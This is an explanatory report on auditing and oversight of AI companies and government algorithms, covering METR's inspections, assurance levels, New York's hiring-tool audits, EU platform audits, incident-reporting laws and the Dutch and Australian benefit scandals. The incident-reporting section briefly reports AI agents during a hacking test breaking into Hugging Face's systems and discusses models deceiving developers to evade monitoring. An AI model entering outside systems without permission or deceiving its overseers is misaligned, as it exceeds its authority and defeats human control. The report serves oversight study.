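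Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models, so the review may not have prompted the announcement.

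METR had also criticised Anthropic in May, when it reviewed the same part of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. An evaluator invited by a company can therefore publish an unfavourable verdict and, as in this case, be invited back.

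In October Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Free use of the models isn't a salary, but judging by the $400,000 of credits at OpenAI, evaluators may not be able to afford an inspection on this scale without it.

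Redaction would be less of a problem if someone outside the company could read the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors publish a shortened version and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. A regulator could then check the auditors' reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

### Staff who talk to inspectors

Interviews are useful only if employees feel free to answer. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

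The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

No public evidence settles which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an evaluator it has invited in. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees may become more cautious, because they can't easily tell which conversations with METR would break the rules. A written protocol would reduce this uncertainty by listing what staff may tell inspectors and through which channels. It could also bar the company from punishing anyone who follows it. An inspector should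 also ask whether managers will attend the interviews or learn who said what.

### Levels of assurance

METR has said that it did not mean to claim it had audited anyone. Its work at OpenAI was an inspection rather than an audit, because the researchers answered agreed questions and did not measure the company against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues would like such engagements to develop into regular audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence to place in an audit. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

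| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of a system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
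| 2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
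| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent audit teams, tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At levels 1 and 2, the auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. An overseer who suspects deception needs level 3 or 4. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

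Neither METR inspection fits the scale neatly. The OpenAI inquiry lasted six days, less than level 1 requires, but it included more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and cost about as much in computing credits as a whole level 1 audit. The Anthropic assessment resembled level 2 in length and access, but it covered only one subject, whereas a level 2 audit would also examine the company's wider safety practices.

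Cotra doubts that verification should come first. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important risks of losing control of AI. She would rather have investigators form their own hypotheses and gather evidence, as scientists do, until there is enough shared knowledge to write standards. Her objection applies less to specific claims. An auditor can check whether a company ran a particular test before a release, though not a claim as vague as "our systems are safe." The levels are more useful for specific claims.

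Both approaches depend on the company's consent unless a government requires access. A level 3 auditor needs the authority to examine any system or decision, and a company that grants this authority voluntarily can also withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay for level 3 audits, and a field experiment with factory auditors in India supports their concern about who pays.

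### The White House Accord

The United States government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The White House announced this deadline on 3 December, along with a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the companies' internal controls. The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

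The accord creates no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or obstructs its auditor. The January standards cover the companies' own controls, but no comparable standards specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be or what access it must get. A company could comply by hiring a firm for three weeks of black-box testing, or by giving a team free access to its offices for a year. The accord also doesn't require the companies to publish the results. METR, by contrast, secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence. Without a similar term, the public might not learn that an auditor's report was incomplete.

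Audit firms and consultancies that comment on the accord have a commercial interest in it, because six very large companies now need to hire auditors. Accenture, a consultancy that also works for many technology companies, is already one of Anthropic's evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work for METR, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which could gain work if audits became routine. These contributors may well be right that more auditing is needed, and they know the subject better than most. But a firm that sells audits has little reason to ask whether a cheaper measure would work as well, or to support independence rules that would exclude it.

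## Do audit and reporting laws change behaviour?

The White House Accord is too new to have produced results, but some audit laws are several years old. New York City has enforced one for hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union have published yearly audits since late 2024. Duties to report AI incidents are more recent. The best evidence on what makes auditors report truthfully comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

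### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The employer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the auditor may not have helped to build or use the tool, and may not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either.

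The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 215 of 412 white men, or 52.2 per cent, and 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0 per cent. White men are the most selected group, so the ratio for Black men is 0.420 ÷ 0.522, or about 0.81. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing the figure, although the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

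Small groups make the ratio unstable. In the example, the tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women, which gives them a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave this group out, because it makes up less than 2 per cent of the 2,571 applicants.

The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. The benefits agency flags 10 per cent of foreign nationals and 4.4 per cent of citizens for investigation. If the auditor counts the people who are not flagged, 90 per cent and 95.6 per cent, the impact ratio is 0.94, close to a perfect 1, even though foreign nationals are 2.25 times as likely to be flagged. Tools that score candidates raise a similar difficulty, because the city's rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If half of the men and half of the women do, the ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews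 only the top 5 per cent could still interview mostly men.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the audits in the autumn of 2023 as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell University graduates. The students and researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

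That figure is not a compliance rate, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two firms with identical software can have different duties. A firm that has posted nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell a firm that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city, a change in behaviour that a count of published audits would miss.

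Employers may also have published mainly flattering results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad published ratio could be used against the employer in a discrimination case. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, so a large employer might rather risk the fine than a lawsuit.

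Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results in a larger collection. For *Auditing the Audits*, they gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier study's, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted here if even one is low. The researchers could find 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 audits from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year a tool stays in use. Some auditors had used invented applicants, which the rule allows when real data is too scarce. Some of them had given those applicants randomly generated scores, so their audits contain no information about how the tool treats anyone.

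In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. The city's example leaves out 250 such people. Among the rest, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the true rate would be 170 out of 640 and the ratio 0.51. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected every one, the ratio would be 1.27. Both extremes are unlikely, but Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the published ratios they could check might be below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the share was still 28 per cent.

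This evidence does not show whether hiring in New York has become fairer, because nobody measured the tools' effects before the law, and the employers that publish audits now are not a representative group.

### The city's enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the department had received none by September 2024, and *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (RiskTemplate, 2026) reports a total of two in two years. Rejected candidates seldom know that software screened them, so few know they may have a reason to complain.

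New York State's comptroller, the state's public auditor, reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. His staff interviewed officials, rechecked 32 companies' published audits that the department had already examined, and telephoned the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the test calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting of results.

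The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these audits, report that the department refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all the possible violations the comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the acceptances because a better complaints form won't help candidates who don't know about the tool.

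The department has since become more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Employers act on such warnings, even though law firms profit from them, so a credible threat of enforcement could raise compliance before the city fines anyone.

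### Yearly audits of online platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent auditor every year, at its own expense, to check whether it meets its duties under the Act. These duties include assessing the risks from its recommendation algorithms, so the audits cover some of the most widely used AI systems. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to set out what it will do or justify taking no action.

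All 19 services due for audit in the first round published reports at the end of 2024, and only Wikipedia's contained no negative conclusion. In the second round, a year later, 19 of the 21 services that had published by early December got a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Of the other two, the pornography site Stripchat got a positive opinion and Snapchat got a positive opinion with comments.

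The totals are harsh because failing one duty can worsen the overall verdict. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) breaks the results down further and finds that negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent between the rounds, while positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. Platforms may have fixed some of the faults, but the change could also reflect the four services that were new in the second round, or some auditors becoming more lenient or learning what their clients would accept. KPMG also audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work.

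X's case supports the less flattering explanation. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers, including on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. X did not start implementing the recommendations, and it hired a different auditor, BDO, for the second round (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid verification badges, advertising archive and refusal to give researchers data. The Commission had published preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before the first audit came out, so the case did not depend on the auditor.

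Auditors have also applied different standards to the same duty. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how eight platforms let influencers label paid posts. Every platform passed, but the auditors interpreted the duty inconsistently, and some tested compliance much more thoroughly than others. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the first reports from all 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. Two platforms with positive opinions may therefore not have met the same standard.

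The reports have still been useful to officials. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) says that the Commission and national regulators spent a year searching the first audits and the platforms' own risk assessments for recurring dangers. A regulator with few staff can use a negative audit opinion to decide where to look first, even if it wouldn't rely on a positive one.

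### Duties to report incidents

Unlike scheduled audits, incident reports are due only when something goes wrong, so the legal definition of an incident determines how much the authorities learn from them.

| Law | Deadline for a report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
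| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days in general, 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Depends on the high-risk rules, which start to apply in December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |

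SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, where catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
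- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger California's reporting duty, as Goyal and colleagues note in the introduction to their study of audit resources. Three of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident exclude a break-in that injures nobody, unless the damage is enormous. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that a hacking test isn't designed to elicit deception, but would still have to show the greater risk. California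 had no legal right to a report on one of the most serious known failures of control over AI agents.

The wording is narrow because developers see minor misbehaviour by their models constantly, and an emergency office that received every case would soon stop reading them. But whether a case must be reported depends almost entirely on how much harm followed, which can be a matter of luck. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, because the same fault may cause a crash next time. A duty to report certain events regardless of harm, such as a model entering an outside computer system without permission, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in on the day OpenAI discovered it.

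New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and takes effect in January 2027, according to GLACIS (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the deadline covers only incidents that the law defines as reportable.

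The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure. It is broader in that it also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company might have to report it if the benefits agency's model unlawfully discriminated against foreign nationals, even if nobody was physically hurt. The separate reporting duty for general-purpose models is already in force, but it concerns models on the EU market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, so it is unclear how far the duty would apply to such a case.

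There is little evidence yet on whether audit and reporting laws change what developers do. From January 2027, California's emergency office is due to publish yearly summaries of incident reports, with the companies' names removed. Few reports could mean that incidents are rare, that the definition is too narrow or that developers aren't reporting. An absence of audits on employers' websites similarly has several possible explanations.

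### An experiment with pollution auditors

Auditors in New York and Europe depend on the companies they audit for their fees. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested what happens when that dependence ends, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. The researchers worked with the board for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. In one group, factories went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. In the other, the researchers changed several rules at once:

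- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Many of the same firms worked under both sets of rules, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their skill or honesty.

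Emissions from factories in the reformed group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group, a modest average effect. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the board could shut them down. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the researchers introduced them all together.

The same four researchers also tested whether the board could get similar results by inspecting more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen factories, and compliance rose only slightly. The board's own inspectors, by contrast, did not have to choose at random, because they already had a good idea of where the extreme polluters were. Information about where to look helps an enforcer more than extra visits alone.

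### How far the result carries over to AI

Every part of the Gujarat scheme that checked the auditors relied on a number that two people could measure independently. If the limit is 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, and a technician measures 300 where the auditor reported 140, the auditor has to explain the difference. No comparable unit exists for the safety of an AI model. Two competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, and neither agreement nor disagreement would prove that one of them had been bribed.

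Auditors calculate even the impact ratio differently, although New York defines it by formula. The denominator is the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one above 1 in 54 per cent of the audits. This happened because auditors differed over which groups to consider when choosing the comparison group. A bonus for accuracy would be unfair and easy to dispute until they all calculated the ratio the same way.

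Random assignment and a common fund don't need an agreed measure, because they remove the auditor's reason to please the client. They would have stopped X from replacing its critical auditor. New York City would be a good place to try them, since Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors and 31 organisations that had posted audits. A random draw is harder to arrange for the most advanced AI models, which only a few companies build and few outsiders can evaluate. Those companies would also resist revealing their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. A regulator could let them object to a named auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, and then draw again.

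A second auditor can recheck the facts in an audit, for example by recalculating a selection rate from the same records, rerunning a test on the same version of a model, or confirming that a document existed on the date claimed. At the benefits agency, a second team could rerun a tenth of the state auditor's paired tests and should get identical scores. Rerunning the tests couldn't settle whether a threshold of 80 is fair. The Gujarat result is therefore strong evidence for changing who appoints and pays AI auditors, but weaker evidence that doing so would make AI systems safer.

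### What makes a duty effective

The European and New York laws differ most clearly in who decides whether the duty applies. The Commission designates the platforms, using a published threshold, and all 19 in the first round produced an audit. New York employers decide for themselves, and about 5 per cent of those in the study had posted an audit. Some of the others surely had no tool to audit, but the city can't tell how many. It could find out by requiring every large employer to declare each year whether it uses such a tool. An employer that uses one but now stays silent would have to comply or make a false statement, and inspectors could check a sample of the denials.

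Publication also works better if the regulator receives the audit first. New York has no central register, and Gerchick and colleagues found that employers were replacing last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. They recommend that the enforcing agency keep a public register that preserves old audits in a standard format. A register would make it harder for employers to commission an audit and then withhold it, especially if auditors had to notify the agency whenever they started an audit.

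Someone also has to read what is reported and be able to act on it. The comptroller's staff found the 17 possible violations in public documents that the city had already reviewed, so lack of access was not the obstacle. Gujarat's worst polluters cut their emissions when the board began to receive accurate readings, because it had the power to close them and had used it before. Employers in New York had little reason to expect the city to contact them at all.

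## How can parliaments and state auditors examine the government's own AI?

Governments enforce audit laws against companies, but they also run AI systems. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventories and classed 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, 2026). Parliaments and state auditors have far stronger legal powers over these systems than METR had at OpenAI. They may be less keen to use those powers, because in a parliamentary system the ministers responsible for a faulty model usually lead the party with the most seats.

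### What a legislature can demand

A legislature can require agencies by law to report on their AI systems. A benefits agency, for example, might have to state every year how many claims its model flagged, how many claimants won on appeal and how the rates differed by nationality. A parliamentary committee then gets these figures without asking, but the agency calculates them itself and need not report anything the law doesn't require. A public register of systems lets legislators, journalists and claimants find out about models they might not otherwise know exist.

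Hearings allow follow-up questions, and a subpoena compels a witness to appear or hand over documents. Both are better for finding out what officials knew than for finding out how a model works. A committee can ask who lowered a model's fraud threshold from 85 to 80 and why, but few members have staff who could test an official's explanation of its scores. Issuing a subpoena usually takes a majority vote, so the governing party can often prevent one.

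A parliament's control over spending can be more effective. In 2003 the US Congress barred the government from spending money to deploy CAPPS II, a system that would have given every airline passenger a risk score, until the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reported on eight issues. These included the accuracy of the data, the number of false alarms and how passengers could appeal. In February 2004 the GAO reported that the agency in charge had fully dealt with only one of the eight, the creation of an oversight board. The government abandoned CAPPS II later that year. The agency had to show that its safeguards worked before it could spend the money, so Congress didn't have to prove that the scores were wrong.

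A law that expires unless parliament renews it also puts the burden of proof on the agency. If the benefits agency's power to score claims lapsed every four years, the agency would have to show parliament evidence that the model worked. But by then it might have dismissed the staff who chose which claims to check, and members might renew the law because the agency could no longer manage without the model.

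Inspectors general can reach files and staff that a committee would struggle to find, but the executive can dismiss the inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

Employees often know about a fault before any overseer does. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee. For an AI system, the law has to protect engineers at the company that built it as well as the agency's officials, since the engineers may be the only people who know that a test went badly. The law also has to name someone who may read trade secrets and claimants' files. Even a good whistleblower law does not make anyone act on the warning.

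### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, a legislature looks for violations on its own initiative by inspecting a sample of an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine decisions, complain and seek redress, and it steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress, whom critics had accused of neglecting oversight, sensibly preferred fire alarms because patrols waste time on agencies that have done nothing wrong. With fire alarms, other people do much of the work of finding violations, and members get the credit for helping constituents.

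This works if people can tell that an agency has wronged them. At the benefits agency, most of the claimants whom the model delays will probably blame slow officials. None of them can see that it flags foreign nationals more often than citizens, because each knows only about her own claim. Requiring the agency to tell every flagged claimant that a model selected her would produce more complaints, but only a patrol can reliably find a fault of this kind, because someone has to compare how often the model flags each group.

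Alarms work better when the harm is obvious, as when someone receives a demand for money they do not owe. Two benefit scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, began with such demands, but both governments took years to stop making them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From April 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a model to choose which claims its staff should check by hand. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the state auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), states that staff received the claims with the highest risk scores, as many as they had time to check. The model used applicants' nationality. The office switched it off in July 2020, and the country's data protection authority judged the use of nationality discriminatory.

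The tax authority often made families repay years of childcare benefit over small errors. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authority penalised families on mere suspicion and pushed tens of thousands of them, many on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, into poverty. The model was only part of the cause, since Chermaine Leysner, whose case Politico describes, received her demand in 2012, a year before the model came into use.

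The authority had evidence of the injustice in its own files. In March 2017 one of its lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote a memo advising it to compensate about 300 parents whose benefits it had wrongly stopped. Managers did not follow her advice, and parliament did not receive the memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman also called for these parents to be compensated in August 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story, and two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions that ministers answered incompletely. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

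Parliament was slow partly because it shared the blame. It had passed the strict repayment rules, and after a fraud scandal in 2013 many members had demanded tougher enforcement. The highest administrative court also upheld the full repayments until 2019. Parents could complain about the debts, but they could not have known about the risk model, which became public only in 2019, according to Politico.

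A related Dutch case suggests that parliament's best chance to examine a system comes before it is used. SyRI was a government program that combined personal data from many agencies to find possible fraudsters. A court in The Hague stopped it in 2020 because the law behind it didn't protect privacy enough or let outsiders check enough of the system. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (2023) studied the case and found that political accountability before deployment is vital but precarious.

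### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that anyone could have checked. From 2016, the government compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person did not supply payslips, the government divided the yearly income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The government would then bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

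In 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for social policy had told it that averaging did not comply with the law. Recipients began complaining publicly within months of the scheme's full launch. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the head of her department in 2017 that it was claiming money people did not owe. That year, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that such debts were unlawful. The department did not appeal or change the scheme, and the rulings were not published, so other recipients could not rely on them.

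The Australian Senate reacted much faster than the Dutch parliament. One of its committees reported in June 2017 and recommended suspending the scheme, but senators from the governing parties dissented and the government, which had counted on saving more than A$1 billion, carried on. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in 2017. In 2023, after a change of government, a royal commission found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by a recipient. By then it had unlawfully raised more than A$1.7 billion in debts against over 400,000 people.

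Better explanations of the software would have made little difference in Australia. The formula was simple, the victims complained early, and a committee reached the right conclusion within a year. But the committee could only make recommendations, and the officials who had the legal advice did not share it with the people who needed it.

### Agencies that do not know what they run

An overseer needs a list of the government's AI systems before it can examine them. US agencies have had to publish inventories of their AI uses for several years, but when the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed those for fiscal year 2022, only five of 20 agencies had given full information about every use. The other 15 had left out required details or made mistakes, and two had listed software that they later decided was not AI.

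The lists have since grown quickly. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) rose from 32 to 282. Better reporting may account for part of the increase. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. It published its first in March 2026, listing seven uses. Two months later, GAO criticised the agency's inconsistent reporting in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026).

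The Netherlands created a public algorithm register after the childcare benefits affair. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used. They named 433 systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. The gap is less alarming because about two-thirds of the systems mainly served internal processes, such as turning speech into text. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems, and they did not know whether 35 per cent of those in use were meeting expectations. The Court also found that the organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, since European law places extra duties on high-risk ones.

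Even a complete inventory of AI could miss the systems that do the most harm. Robodebt divided people's annual income by 26 to estimate what they earned each fortnight, a calculation few agencies would list as artificial intelligence. A register for overseers should therefore include any automated rule that affects what people receive or owe, however simple.

Local overseers have an even harder task. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024), from the Dutch data protection authority, says that local councillors doubt their own knowledge of AI and that only a few local audit offices have examined it. One of them, Rotterdam's, warned in 2021 that the city's model for predicting welfare fraud might be using factors such as gender and neighbourhood. Compact reports that Leijten raised the matter in the national parliament, but the interior minister declined to order a national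 investigation, partly because cities were responsible for investigating their own systems.

Caputo thinks AI could help with the shortage of expertise. He describes the US Congress as "structurally incapable" of overseeing federal agencies, because members have little time and their staff cannot match the agencies' specialists. Under his proposal, congressional staff would use an AI assistant to examine the records behind a new regulation. They might ask it which assumptions produced a cost estimate, and how the conclusion would change under different ones. He acknowledges that this would not help if members preferred to avoid overseeing agencies and blame them for unpopular results.

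### How a state auditor works without reading the model

In 2021 the GAO published an accountability framework for AI that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each, it lists practices for organisations to follow, questions for auditors to ask and ways to obtain evidence. At the benefits agency, an auditor would ask who is responsible for the model, where the past fraud cases came from, how the agency measures errors, and what would lead it to withdraw the model. She could answer all of these from documents and interviews.

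In 2024, the GAO used 11 of the framework's practices to assess a Department of Homeland Security tool that searches reports of cyber threats for personal data. The department had fully followed four of the practices. It had not documented where the tool's data came from or checked that the data were reliable. Its inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but officials told the GAO that one was not AI.

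In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms. It chose systems that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, so the results do not represent the whole government. It assessed governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, and applied ethical principles across all four.

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it controlled every risk on the list and to supply documents as proof. They rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, the remaining risk was high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. At least two auditors made the first assessment, which the whole team then discussed. The organisation could respond with more evidence. An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on any important point.

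| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result and main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Scores applications for Covid support by risk | Failed: weak IT controls |
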